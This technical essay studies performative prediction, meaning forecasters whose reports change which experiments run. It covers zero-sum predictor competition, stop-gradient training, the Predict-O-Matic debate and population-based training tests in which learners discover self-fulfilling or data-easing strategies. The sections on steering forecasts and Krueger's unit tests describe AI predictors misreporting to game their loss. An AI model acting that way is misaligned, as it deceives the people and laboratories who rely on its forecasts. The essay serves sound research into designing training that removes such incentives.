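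Shares solve the steering problem, but they don't always elicit accurate probabilities. If an experiment has only two possible results, its expected utility determines their probabilities. But with three results worth 0, 5 and 10, an expert who believes they are equally likely can report probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 without penalty, because the expected utility is 5 either way. The laboratory must also put a value on every outcome, which Hudson considers difficult in general. And the shares give the forecaster a stake in how experiments turn out, which is strange if people intend to trust it because it has no such stake.

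### Two predictors in competition

Hudson keeps the accuracy score but removes the gain from steering by making two or more predictors compete. Each predictor's final score is its own accuracy score minus the average accuracy score of its rivals on the same result, so the final scores always sum to zero. If one predictor steers the laboratory towards an easy experiment, its rivals' accuracy scores rise as much as its own, which cancels the gain.

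Suppose two predictors in the A/B loop both have access to the true probabilities, and the selector uses the higher of their two forecasts for B. If one reports 0.1 and the other reports 0.5, B still runs half the time, and the predictor reporting 0.1 has a net loss of 0.255. If both report 0.1, neither has an advantage, but either could switch to 0.5, which would make B run more often and earn a net gain of 0.255 at the other's expense. The shared false forecast is therefore unstable, although both predictors have a lower ordinary loss while it lasts.

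Hudson's main theorem covers a decision maker who considers only the most favourable forecast for each option and takes the option that looks best. If there are at least two predictors, all of them know the true probabilities, and their accuracy score is symmetric and strictly proper, then in every equilibrium the decision maker takes its preferred option and the forecasts for that option are honest. An equilibrium is a set of forecasts where no predictor could do better by changing only its own.

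In any equilibrium, each predictor's expected score is zero, because an honest predictor never expects a negative score, whichever option is chosen, and the scores sum to zero. If the decision maker takes an inferior option because some predictor has overstated its value, a rival can tell the truth about that option without changing the choice and earn a positive expected score. If a predictor understates the value of the best option, a rival can describe it honestly, get it chosen and also earn a positive expected score. Both cases contradict the expected score of zero, so neither can be an equilibrium.

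Hudson proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve the result, and concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. The decision maker has more flexibility in choosing a decision rule. With two predictors, averaging their forecasts also works if the decision maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more, averaging may fail because one honest predictor may be unable to outweigh the others. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024) proved that averaging still works for larger groups if predictors can form coalitions, because the others can then jointly exploit a single liar.

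Under the theorem, predictors have no strict reason to be accurate about options that have no chance of selection, which matters in a laboratory that wants forecasts for all its candidates. Hudson proposes randomizing only among options the decision maker would be willing to take. Under some regularity conditions on the selector, predictors then do strictly better by being honest about every option with a positive chance of selection. Competition has a clear advantage here over the method of Chen and colleagues, which requires a positive chance for every option, including the dangerous ones.

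The assumption that all predictors know the truth is harder to satisfy. Suppose one predictor knows that B succeeds half the time while its rival mistakenly reports 0.2. The better-informed predictor has an expected gain of 0.112 if it honestly reports 0.5, but 0.122 if it reports about 0.59, because the higher report makes the laboratory run B more often and the rival is wrong about B. The solar-and-wind example has the same problem, with the previous market forecast in place of the rival. Hudson is less worried about differences in information when both predictions come from the same model, but calls for theoretical work that relaxes the assumption.

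Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialized neural network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker tended to choose actions with high predicted utility. Hudson let the training gradient pass through each forecast's effect on the decision so that the model could learn to steer the decision. In one version of the competition, the model competed against an identical copy of itself. In another, the same model produced two slightly different forecasts through dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network.

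The model trained without competition became the most accurate of the three on the actions taken, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The decision maker's utility levelled off at the same time. Under both forms of competition, accuracy across all actions and utility kept improving. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, averaged the forecasts or used more than two predictors. Dropout made the predictors disagree slightly, but this did not lead to dishonesty. That is some reassurance about unequal information, though two separately trained predictors could differ far more.

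A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer. The dropout version of the competition removed this behavior faster and more thoroughly than cutting the gradient through the decision, a method Hudson likens to training only on historical data. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as cutting the gradient, because the two methods produce nearly identical parameter updates. A laboratory whose training already lacks this gradient would therefore gain little from making a predictor compete against its own copy.

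## What gradient descent on recorded results optimizes

Hudson's simulated forecaster learned to steer because its training gradient included each forecast's effect on the decision. The gradient in ordinary retraining omits this effect. Engineers use gradient descent to adjust the predictor's parameters so that it would have given higher probabilities to the recorded results of past experiments. For each record, gradient descent computes a per-example gradient, the direction of parameter change that would reduce the loss on that result with the record treated as fixed. It then moves the parameters slightly in the average of these directions and repeats the process.

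To find out what this leaves out, write the total loss of the loop as a sum over the possible experiments:

L(θ) = Σ s_a(θ) ℓ_a(θ).

Here θ stands for the predictor's parameters, s_a is the selection probability of experiment a, and ℓ_a is the expected loss on a when it runs. Both depend on θ, because the parameters determine the forecasts and the selector reads the forecasts. The product rule of calculus therefore splits the derivative in two:

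dL/dθ = Σ s_a (dℓ_a/dθ) + Σ ℓ_a (ds_a/dθ).

The sum on the left, the forecast term, is how the loss changes when the forecasts change and the mix of experiments stays the same. The sum on the right, the data term, is how the loss changes when the mix of experiments changes. Training on recorded results computes only the forecast term. A share s_a of the records comes from experiment a, and each of those contributes dℓ_a/dθ on average, so the average of the per-example gradients is the forecast term.

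In the A/B loop, the report q can stand in for the parameters. The forecast term is (q − 0.5)/(1 − q), and the data term is the expected loss on B minus the loss of 0.056 on A. At the honest report of 0.5, the forecast term is 0 and the data term is 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637. The full derivative is therefore 0.637, which is positive, so lowering q from 0.5 reduces the total loss. An optimizer of the whole loop would lower the report, while ordinary training would leave it at 0.5.

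Suppose the laboratory runs a thousand experiments at q = 0.5. About 500 are runs of B, and half of those succeed. Each success contributes −2 to the sum of the derivatives and each failure contributes +2, so the runs of B sum to zero. The runs of A contribute nothing because q doesn't enter the forecast for A. At q = 0.49, the laboratory would have run B about ten fewer times, which would have lowered the total loss by 6.4, while the slightly worse forecast would have raised it by 0.1. But the records come only from experiments run at q = 0.5, so the sum of the derivatives doesn't include the reduction from running B less often.

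| Report for B | Forecast term | Data term | Full derivative | Ordinary training | Whole-loop optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.500 | 0.860 | 2.360 | Lowers q | Lowers q |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0 | 0.637 | 0.637 | Leaves q alone | Lowers q |
| 0.2 | −0.375 | 0.860 | 0.485 | Raises q | Lowers q |
| 0.1 | −0.444 | 1.148 | 0.704 | Raises q | Lowers q |

The result does not depend on this selector. Under a proper scoring rule, the expected loss on each experiment is lowest at the honest forecast, so dℓ_a/dθ is zero for every experiment once all the forecasts are honest. The selection probabilities only weight these gradients, so their sum is also zero. It therefore doesn't matter that the file mixes records from rounds with different selection probabilities. A predictor too small to forecast every experiment accurately will favour accuracy on the experiments that run most often, but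 no update rewards it for changing which ones those are. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the loop contains an incentive to steer, and this training method hides it.

Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* describes the same split for neural networks. The weights affect the loss through a "legitimate" channel, the quality of the prediction on a single case, and an "illegitimate" one, the influence of one answer on other cases. Training optimizes only through the legitimate channel. According to Demski, this is because training weakens a strategy of sacrificing one case for others wherever it makes the sacrifice, and so strengthens patterns in the network that don't make it. In the A/B loop, a report of 0.1 sacrifices accuracy on the runs of B. On average, training on those runs raises the report again, and nothing in the file counteracts this.

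### Stable and optimal predictors

The analysis so far covers one update. Research on performative prediction covers what happens over many rounds when a model's use changes the data it later receives. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use the model with parameters θ. Each data point contains an input and an outcome, so the framework covers forecasts that change which experiments run as well as forecasts that change results. The paper's "performative risk", the expected loss of θ on D(θ), is the total loss of the loop.

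An optimal point is a θ with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a θ with the lowest loss on the data it leads to, D(θ), when that data is held fixed, so retraining returns the same model. Except at the edge of the allowed range, the forecast term is zero at a stable point, whereas the forecast and data terms add up to zero at an optimal point.

In the A/B loop, a report of 0.5 is stable. B succeeds half the time however rarely it runs, so with plenty of data, retraining moves any report above zero to 0.5 in one round. Recovery from a very low report can be slow when there is little data. The optimal report, zero, is also stable, but only because B then never runs and so produces no results that would correct the report. Keeping B's selection probability at 0.05 or more removes this second stable point.

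Prediction is harder when a forecast changes the result, because the target then moves. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a traffic forecast that drivers respond to. Suppose a trip normally takes 30 minutes, and each extra minute in the forecast keeps enough people off the road to shorten the trip by half a minute. A forecast of 40 minutes then leads to a trip of 25. After engineers retrain the model on that result, it forecasts 25, and the trip takes 32.5. Later forecasts are 32.5, 28.75 and 30.6, approaching 30. If each extra minute shortened the trip by a full minute, the forecasts would alternate between 40 and 20 indefinitely.

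Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point when

ε < γ/β.

The constant ε measures how sensitive the data are to the model. A one-unit change in the parameters moves the data distribution by at most ε in earth mover's distance (the smallest total distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other). A one-unit change in either the parameters or a data point changes the gradient of the loss by at most β. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which must curve upward at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the traffic example, if the loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so this distance halves every round.

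The theorem assumes unlimited data in each round and an exact best fit. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the theorem's conditions is dropped. If the loss is linear, retraining can jump between the extremes −1 and 1 however weak the model's influence. In another example, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so no stable point exists and retraining alternates between 1 and 0. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues find the same threshold for the small steps of gradient descent. When the model's influence is below γ/β, a suitable step size always leads to the stable point, but at or above γ/β, gradient descent fails on some problems whatever step sizes are used.

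The A/B loop doesn't meet these conditions, since the loss on A doesn't depend on q and γ is therefore zero. It still converges, because the conditions guard against predictions that change the outcomes, and B's success rate stays at 0.5 whatever the predictor reports. A builder whose forecasts affect only selection can therefore worry less about oscillation than this literature might suggest, and more about experiments no longer being run.

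Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also compare releasing a new version of the model after every data point ("greedy" deployment) with collecting many data points before each release ("lazy" deployment). Both converge to the stable point under the theorem's conditions. In their experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when the model had little influence on the data, and lazy deployment did better when it had more. Most laboratories already use lazy deployment because retraining after every experiment is inconvenient.

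Neural networks weaken these guarantees because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by letting the data depend on a model's predictions rather than its parameters, which suits a laboratory whose selector uses the model's forecasts, not its weights. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), results that don't assume convexity reach only approximate solutions, where the gradient is small but not necessarily zero. Data can also drift for reasons unrelated to the model, such as ageing reagents. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies the two sources of change together.

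### Why a stable predictor need not be optimal

When forecasts affect results, the stable forecast can differ from the one with the lowest expected error, as a biased coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. With one choice of constants, the chance of heads is 0.7 plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. The stable forecast is 0.75, because it makes the chance of heads exactly 0.75. Its expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.833 raises the chance of heads to only 0.767, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because the coin becomes more predictable by enough to outweigh the forecast's inaccuracy. In general, if the coin's own bias is μ and the forecast's influence is ε, the stable forecast exceeds 0.5 by μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one by μ/(1 − 2ε).

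In the traffic example, however, the stable forecast is also optimal. The weather and the forecast fully determine the trip time, so the stable forecast has zero loss and steering the trip time cannot lower it. Stable and optimal forecasts differ when results are uncertain and the model can influence how uncertain they are.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between any stable point and any optimal point is at most 2L_zε/γ, where L_z is the fastest rate at which the loss changes as a data point changes. The two are therefore close when the influence is weak (small ε) and the loss is strongly curved (large γ). The bound sets no limit in the A/B loop, where γ is zero and the stable report of 0.5 is half the scale away from the optimal one.

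Many researchers in this field regard the gap as a defect of retraining. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal and look for conditions for minimizing the performative risk directly. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split the derivative as above, observe that repeated gradient descent uses only the part with the data held fixed, and build an algorithm, performative gradient descent (PerfGD), that estimates both parts.

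The algorithm begins with several ordinary updates and deploys the model after each one. From each batch of data, it estimates a summary of the distribution, such as the mean. It then estimates how the data respond to the model by comparing changes in the summary between deployments with changes in the parameters. It combines this estimate with an assumed formula for the distribution to calculate the data term, which it adds to the usual gradient.

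In one example from Izzo and colleagues, the model chooses a number θ between −1 and 1, and its loss is θ times a random quantity with mean a_1θ + a_0. If a_0 is 1 and a_1 is 2, refitting the model completely each round makes θ swing between −1 and 1. Small gradient steps can settle only at θ = −0.5, where the expected loss is zero. The optimum is θ = −0.25, with an expected loss of −0.125. Izzo and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the data, PerfGD converges to the neighbourhood of the optimum, which could help a bank that wants fewer bad loans.

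The same addition would harm a laboratory that wants honest forecasts, because in the A/B loop it would drive q from 0.5 to zero. A builder is unlikely to install PerfGD by accident. It requires at least as many earlier deployments as the model has parameters, so it can't be used in this form on a large network. But other ways of estimating the data term are much less demanding, and some are standard tools for training agents.

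### Score-maximizing and retrained forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues ask which kinds of training give honest forecasts. In their model, a forecaster reports probabilities p, and the true probabilities then become f(p). A report is honest if it is a fixed point of f, meaning that p = f(p). For the technician who takes extra care over B after a favourable forecast, f(q) is 0.5 + q/9, so the honest report is 0.5625.

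The two-term derivative helps explain why, as Oesterheld and colleagues prove, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. The forecast term is zero at a fixed point, so the point can be optimal only if the data term is also zero. For a smooth influence function drawn at random, under mild conditions on the distribution, the probability of this is zero. In the technician's case, the data term is −0.028.

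The resulting error depends on how steeply f rises. For log loss and two outcomes, their bound is about 0.22 times the slope. In the technician's case, the bound is 0.025 and the best-scoring report has an error of 0.008. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated linear influence, the best-scoring report differed from the truth by an average of 0.100 (median 0.076), measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities. The simulations calculated these reports directly and did not train a predictor, so they show how much a forecaster could gain by distortion, not how often a trained one distorts.

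For training, the paper offers proofs. Repeated gradient descent on sampled results follows what programmers call a stop-gradient objective. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat some quantity as constant while differentiating, and the constant here is f(p). With log loss and two outcomes, the average update to the report is proportional to

(f(p) − p) / (p(1 − p)).

Each step therefore moves the forecast toward the success rate that the forecast itself produced. If the steps are small enough and the slope of f at a fixed point is less than γ/β in size, all forecasts close enough to that point converge to it. Here γ and β bound the curvature of the expected score of an honest report. With two outcomes, the curvature has only one direction, so γ and β are equal and any slope between −1 and 1 is enough. The technician's slope of 1/9 meets this condition. If engineers refit the predictor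 fully each round, its report goes from 0.5 to 0.556 and then 0.562, and does not converge to 0.571, the report that would score best.

Ordinary training takes the gradient of the score on each result that occurred, then averages those gradients. Averaging the scores first and then taking the gradient, with f(p) free to vary, gives the full derivative and leads to the distorted report. Oesterheld and colleagues find the same difference in online learning, where an algorithm's regret is how far it falls short of the best alternative forecasts. If they measure regret on the results that the algorithm's own forecasts produced, low regret amounts to small prediction errors. If each alternative also changed the results, low regret would require the distorted forecasts.

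These theorems assume that somebody scores every forecast, so they don't cover selection. In the A/B loop, the forecaster has no influence on results and still scores best by reporting zero, although the bound on distortion, taken literally, implies that it will be honest because the slope of f is zero. The incentive there depends on how strongly the selector responds to q. The data term is the change in B's selection probability per unit of q, multiplied by the difference in loss between B and A. If a change in q moved that probability only a tenth as much, with B still running half the time at q = 0.5, the data term at the honest report would fall from 0.637 to 0.064 and the best-scoring report would be 0.468 instead of zero. A builder can therefore weaken the incentive to misreport by making the selector less responsive, whatever the training method.

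### The argument over Predict-O-Matic

In 2019, before any of these papers appeared, writers on AI safety were arguing about what gradient descent would do in this setting. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a powerful prediction machine, raised the possibility that such a machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies. John_Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that it would not do so by default, and offered $100 to the first person who could explain crisply what might go wrong.

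John_Maxwell bases his argument on the claim that a learning algorithm has little information about its own place in the world. Given data about itself, it searches for patterns in them as it would in any other data, which he calls dualism. It also can't take its forecast into account while making it, because the forecast doesn't exist yet. He contrasts this with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued but realizes that saying so in print would lower the price. The analyst then looks for a column that will still be true after readers have acted on it. John_Maxwell argues that ordinary prediction doesn't include this additional search.

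Lukas Finnveden objected that training could push a machine toward self-fulfilling forecasts even if it had no self-knowledge. If the machine forecasts real events and engineers define its loss by what happens next, training should favor versions whose forecasts come true, whether or not anyone intended it. John_Maxwell answered that gradient descent fits parameters to pairs of situations and outcomes, and does not account for future rounds of training on future data. Finnveden granted that it calculates the gradient "while assuming that the data stays constant", but he expected a cruder algorithm, one that made random changes in proportion to its errors, to end up looking for fixed points. They disagreed, they concluded, because John_Maxwell had supervised learning on existing data in mind, while Finnveden was thinking of something closer to reinforcement learning.

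John_Maxwell was right about the update. The A/B loop is live, yet gradient descent on its records still omits the data term, so Finnveden's distinction between fixed data and live forecasting does not settle the matter. The term returns only if some part of training gives a forecast credit for the data that arrived after it. Finnveden's random-change rule might do this, since it responds to the loss each version later incurs.

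Finnveden was right, however, that live training tends to end at fixed points when forecasts affect results. Later proofs by Perdomo, Oesterheld and their colleagues bear this out, although for a reason that neither of them gave. Each update moves the forecasts toward the results, the results shift with the forecasts, and the process often settles where forecasts and results agree. Demski made a similar point in the comments, imagining a person who often does what the machine predicts. The machine learns the person's habits, its predictions strengthen them, and the behaviour becomes increasingly regular, although the learning algorithm never searches for a fixed point.

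### Where training leads and what it teaches

As Demski's example shows, the derivation gives the direction of each update but not where training ends. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in a town where readers withdraw money if a run seems likely. Their formula for the readers' response has three honest forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. If engineers repeatedly refit the forecast to what happened, a predictor that starts at 55% ends at 10%, and one that starts at 65% ends at 90%. Neither predictor has an incentive to save or ruin the bank, but the likelihood of a run depends on the starting forecast.

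Vanessa Kosoy offered another case in reply to John_Maxwell. A machine predicts one of two outcomes, say rain or sun. A prediction of rain comes true 99% of the time, and a prediction of sun always comes true. The machine learns how often each outcome occurs and predicts each at that rate, but its model leaves out the effect of its predictions. Kosoy argues that it will end up always predicting sun. If it starts by predicting rain half the time, rain occurs 49.5% of the time, so the learned rate drops to 49.5%, and each further complete refit lowers it by 1% of its current value. After 69 refits, the machine predicts rain about a quarter of the time. The weather eventually becomes perfectly predictable, although no update rewarded the machine for making it more predictable.

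When forecasts affect only selection, the honest forecast for B is the same wherever training begins, so this kind of drift can't change it. Chance can still push a forecast low enough that B hardly ever runs. An outer loop that compares trained predictors by their later losses and keeps the best can also bring back the pressure that each update leaves out.

The derivation also doesn't determine what a trained predictor will do in situations unlike its training records. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that even if training sets the right incentives on its examples, the resulting model may pursue a different objective elsewhere. In the exchange over Predict-O-Matic, a commenter called evhub argued that a machine with enough data about itself will need some model of itself. Since training favours simple solutions, evhub reasoned, the machine may use the same machinery for that model as for its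 predictions, and so come to treat the two as the same thing. John_Maxwell disagreed, but allowed that a machine trained on records of its own past forecasts and their outcomes might learn to make its forecasts more self-fulfilling.

Suppose two predictors both output 0.99 for A and 0.5 for B, and the laboratory is considering an experiment C that it has never run. One predictor outputs its honest estimate for C, while the other outputs whatever value will keep the laboratory from running C. Both predictors fit the existing records equally well, so gradient descent on those records does not favor the honest one.

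## Selection among trained predictors

Laboratories usually try several training settings, save several versions of a predictor, and continue with whichever has the lowest loss. An outer loop is any process that compares trained models or training settings and keeps some of them. If each candidate's loss comes from experiments that its own forecasts helped choose, the outer loop restores the data term that gradient descent omits.

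Suppose two copies of the A/B laboratory run for a month, one with an honest predictor and one with a predictor that reports 0.1 for B. A manager who compares their average losses will keep the second. This can happen even if nobody trained that predictor to steer, because the comparison also favours predictors whose forecasts for B are too low by chance.

Which predictor is selected depends on which model's forecasts helped select the test data. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) defines the "decoupled performative risk" DPR(θ, θ′) as the loss of model θ′ on the data that result from using model θ. A model's loss on the data that result from its own use is therefore DPR(θ, θ). Testing all candidates on the same data holds the first argument fixed, so no candidate scores better because its own outputs made the data easier to predict.

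| Source of the test data | Loss of the honest predictor | Loss of the predictor reporting 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each predictor's own forecasts | 0.375 | 0.171 |
| The other predictor's forecasts | 0.120 | 0.630 |
| A fair coin toss between A and B | 0.375 | 0.630 |

Population-based training automates such comparisons. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes it as gradient descent interrupted by copying. Many networks train in parallel, each receives a fitness score F, and copies of fitter networks replace others. In that paper's version, a network's chance of being chosen for copying is proportional to exp(F).

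If F is the negative of the total loss, one full round of copying changes the population's average report for B by about −v(dL/dq), where v is the variance of the reports. This is a gradient descent step on the total loss with step size v. At q = 0.5 the full derivative is 0.637, so if the reports have a standard deviation of 0.05, one round lowers their average by about 0.0016. No per-example gradient would move the reports in this direction.

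### A forecast that buys an easier target

In a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues warned that adding an outer loop to online training could give a learner a reason to change its own data. In their 2020 paper, Krueger and colleagues developed this warning into two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

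In the supervised test, a predictor repeatedly forecasts two random numbers with mean zero. It is scored by squared error, so the best forecast for each number is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance at the next step. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss and removes the other number's variance from the next one. If each number normally has variance 1, an honest predictor has an expected loss of 2 per step, while one that always forecasts just above 0.5 for one number has an expected loss of about 1.25.

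Learners trained with plain gradient descent passed this test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which replaced the worst-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the best-scoring 20% every T steps. Each copy included the learner's parameters and its learning rate, the only hyperparameter, which the method also altered slightly at random. With large populations, the learners often failed the test and moved their forecasts towards the value that removed the other number's variance.

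Gradient descent itself produces the variation that copying needs. The number that the predictor has to overstate has a variance of 1, so each update moves the forecast randomly. At a learning rate of 0.1, the forecast would be above 0.5 about 7% of the time, and at 0.01 almost never. In a large population, some learner will probably be above 0.5 when the outer loop compares the learners, and the loop may copy it because its loss on the other number is low.

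### A game against one's own last move

The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here an agent plays against its own previous action, which it can't observe.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

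Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −1/2, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The designers wanted the agent to defect, because this would show that training had taught it to maximize only the current reward. They trained it with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and set the discount factor to zero so that later rewards didn't count.

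Without an outer loop, the agents almost always learned to defect. With population-based training, they often learned to cooperate, although their own learning rule was unchanged. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 and found that cooperation required a large enough population and a short interval between outer-loop steps. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more opportunities to copy it.

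Failure can occur even at an interval of one step, when the outer loop uses only the latest reward and so seems as short-sighted as the agent. This is because the latest reward depends partly on the agent's previous action, and an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too. The paper illustrates this with five cooperating agents, each earning 0. One switches to defection, earns 1/2, and is copied over a second agent. At the next step, the original defector earns −1/2 because it is playing against its own earlier defection, while the copy earns 1/2.

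The defectors soon disappear with the payoffs Krueger and colleagues use, although their paper describes a repeating cycle. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts copying cooperators over them. Two steps after that, no defectors remain, because an agent gains from defecting only while it still benefits from its earlier cooperation.

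### Longer horizons and mistaken credit

Population-based training could reveal the incentive either by evaluating agents over a longer period or by using the correlation between an agent's current behaviour and the situation its past behaviour created. These explanations were tested separately.

Another experiment tested the longer period by replacing the copying with a second REINFORCE algorithm, which adjusted the agent's parameters to increase its total reward over the last T steps. The agents cooperated only when T was greater than one. With T = 1, the total contains no later reward, so nothing offsets the immediate gain from defecting. An outer loop that adds up enough later results can therefore have the same effect as copying.

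For the correlation, they used Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, and with a discount factor of zero that estimate was the average reward that had followed the action. The agent chose the action with the higher estimate but acted at random 10% of the time. In three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat itself, it mostly saw cooperation after cooperation and defection after defection, which made cooperation look about as good as defection on average.

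The failure occurred in 10 of 30 runs and persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. But to produce it, the researchers had to give the agent an artificial memory of defecting after a defection and start it as if it had just cooperated. Without this, the agent always learned to defect. Q-learning can evidently misassign credit in this way, but the experiment provides little evidence of how often it would do so in practice.

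A laboratory manager comparing predictors in a spreadsheet can make the same mistake. If the lab chose June's experiments using May's forecasts, June's loss depends partly on which predictor was in use in May. When the same predictor was used in both months and its May forecasts led the lab to choose experiments that were easy to predict, the manager will credit the predictor's skill for a low June loss that is partly due to the easier experiments.

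### The simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also tested population-based training in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers interested in what they saw became more likely to return. The recommender was a small neural network that learned by gradient descent to predict which article a reader would click. Every ten steps, the outer loop compared the accuracy of 20 recommenders and copied the better ones, without changing any training settings. The researchers ran 20 trials with copying and 20 matching trials without it.

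With copying, accuracy rose faster, but the readership and readers' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. A more accurate recommender might produce faster change even if selection did not reward it for doing so, so the researchers also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less shift than plain training below 60% accuracy and more shift above 60%. The researchers concluded that only relatively strong recommenders could exploit the incentive.

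The comparison doesn't fully separate forecasting skill from the effects of the shift, because a readership dominated by one type is easier to predict. Two recommenders could therefore be equally accurate for different reasons. The pattern also held only when the mix of readers started out roughly even and changed faster than the readers' interests. The simulation shows that copying can amplify a shift, but it doesn't estimate the effect in a real news service or laboratory.

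### Rotating learners through environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each to a different copy at every step. If N is larger than the interval between comparisons, the outer loop scores each learner before it returns to an environment it has already been in. A learner that makes its environment easier therefore helps a rival, as in the row of the first table where each predictor faces data chosen by the other.

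Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain training in both unit tests. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also made every Q-learning run pass.

In the news service, rotating recommenders among the 20 readerships did not significantly change the rate or extent of the shift under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly hindered learning. The readerships began alike but diverged, so a recommender that had adapted to one might be poorly suited to the next. The researchers had expected the method to be unsuitable there for this reason. A laboratory could rotate predictors among several queues of similar experiments, but rotating them between a lipid laboratory and a protein laboratory would probably fail in the same way.

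### Population-based training since 2020

Later research has mostly tried to improve population-based training. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) attributes the method's greediness to discarding a quarter of the population at each comparison, which leaves networks too little time to escape poor solutions. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) describes an earlier variant, FIRE-PBT, that reduces greediness by giving some subpopulations long-term objectives and others short-term ones. Where forecasts affect later data, a longer horizon could also give a network more credit for experiments that its earlier forecasts had made easier.

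Researchers now use the method on language models too. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the lineage that produced the fittest checkpoint (a saved version of a model) and finds that this lineage moved repeatedly between training regimes. The outer loop also adjusted the number of responses the model generated for each training scenario, which tended to rise late in training. An outer loop can therefore already influence how a language model's training data are produced, but it would reward easier data only if they also made the fitness test easier.

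Few follow-ups to the unit tests appear to have been published. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by an author of the 2020 paper, proposes fine-tuning a language model on the prisoner's dilemma with rewards for the current step only. It reports no results and notes that the test was meant for learning algorithms rather than finished models. If the experimenter instead explained the goal in a prompt, a failure would be hard to interpret and might depend on the wording.

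### Outer loops in an ordinary project

Even without population-based training, several familiar practices create an outer loop when they compare models on data that the models influenced.

| Practice | What competes | Risky test data | Fairer test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter search | Models trained with different settings | Results from each model's own live trial | A held-out set fixed before the search |
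| Choice of checkpoint | Saved versions of one model | Results gathered while each version was in use | The same randomly chosen new experiments for every version |
| Early stopping | One model at successive moments in training | A validation set that grows during training | A validation set fixed before training |
| Choice of model line | Whole development projects | Each project's average loss last quarter | Randomly chosen experiments that every project forecasts in advance |

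Most hyperparameter searches use a common held-out set. Earlier predictors may have influenced what is in it, but all the new candidates are scored on the same records, so none gains by having made them easier to predict. A candidate can gain this way when engineers try each setting in the live laboratory and compare the resulting losses.

Early stopping ends training when the loss on a validation set stops falling. Suppose engineers add new results to that set as training proceeds, and B's share of them falls from 50% to 40%. An honest predictor's average loss on new results drops from 0.375 to 0.311 even though the predictor hasn't improved, and training may continue as a result. If B's share rises instead, the rule may end training while the model is still learning.

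Scoring every checkpoint on the same new results is much better than scoring each on its own results, but the comparison is still biased if one checkpoint chose the experiments. Suppose every candidate experiment succeeds half the time, and two equally good predictors independently report 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 for each. The laboratory runs only the experiments for which the first predictor reports 0.6. Errors then add an average of 0.020 per run to the first predictor's loss, but only 0.014 to the second's. The first predictor looks worse because the laboratory selected its overestimates.

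If forecasts can change the results, selection can be biased towards the version in use. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse a worst case in which the people in a sample fulfil a model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite. The model then does well on the data it influenced and badly elsewhere. A laboratory can guard against this by recording the forecasts for the test experiments and hiding them from staff until the results are in. Bengio and colleagues' definition of consequence-invariant training also covers the rule for choosing checkpoints.

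The choice between model lines is the easiest to overlook, because developers may make it in a meeting rather than in code. They might continue with the line that has had the lowest loss for several months. But the lines may have had different selectors and kinds of experiment, so their losses may not be comparable. If every line forecasts the same random sample of experiments each month, developers can compare forecasting skill directly and judge the usefulness of each line's chosen experiments separately.

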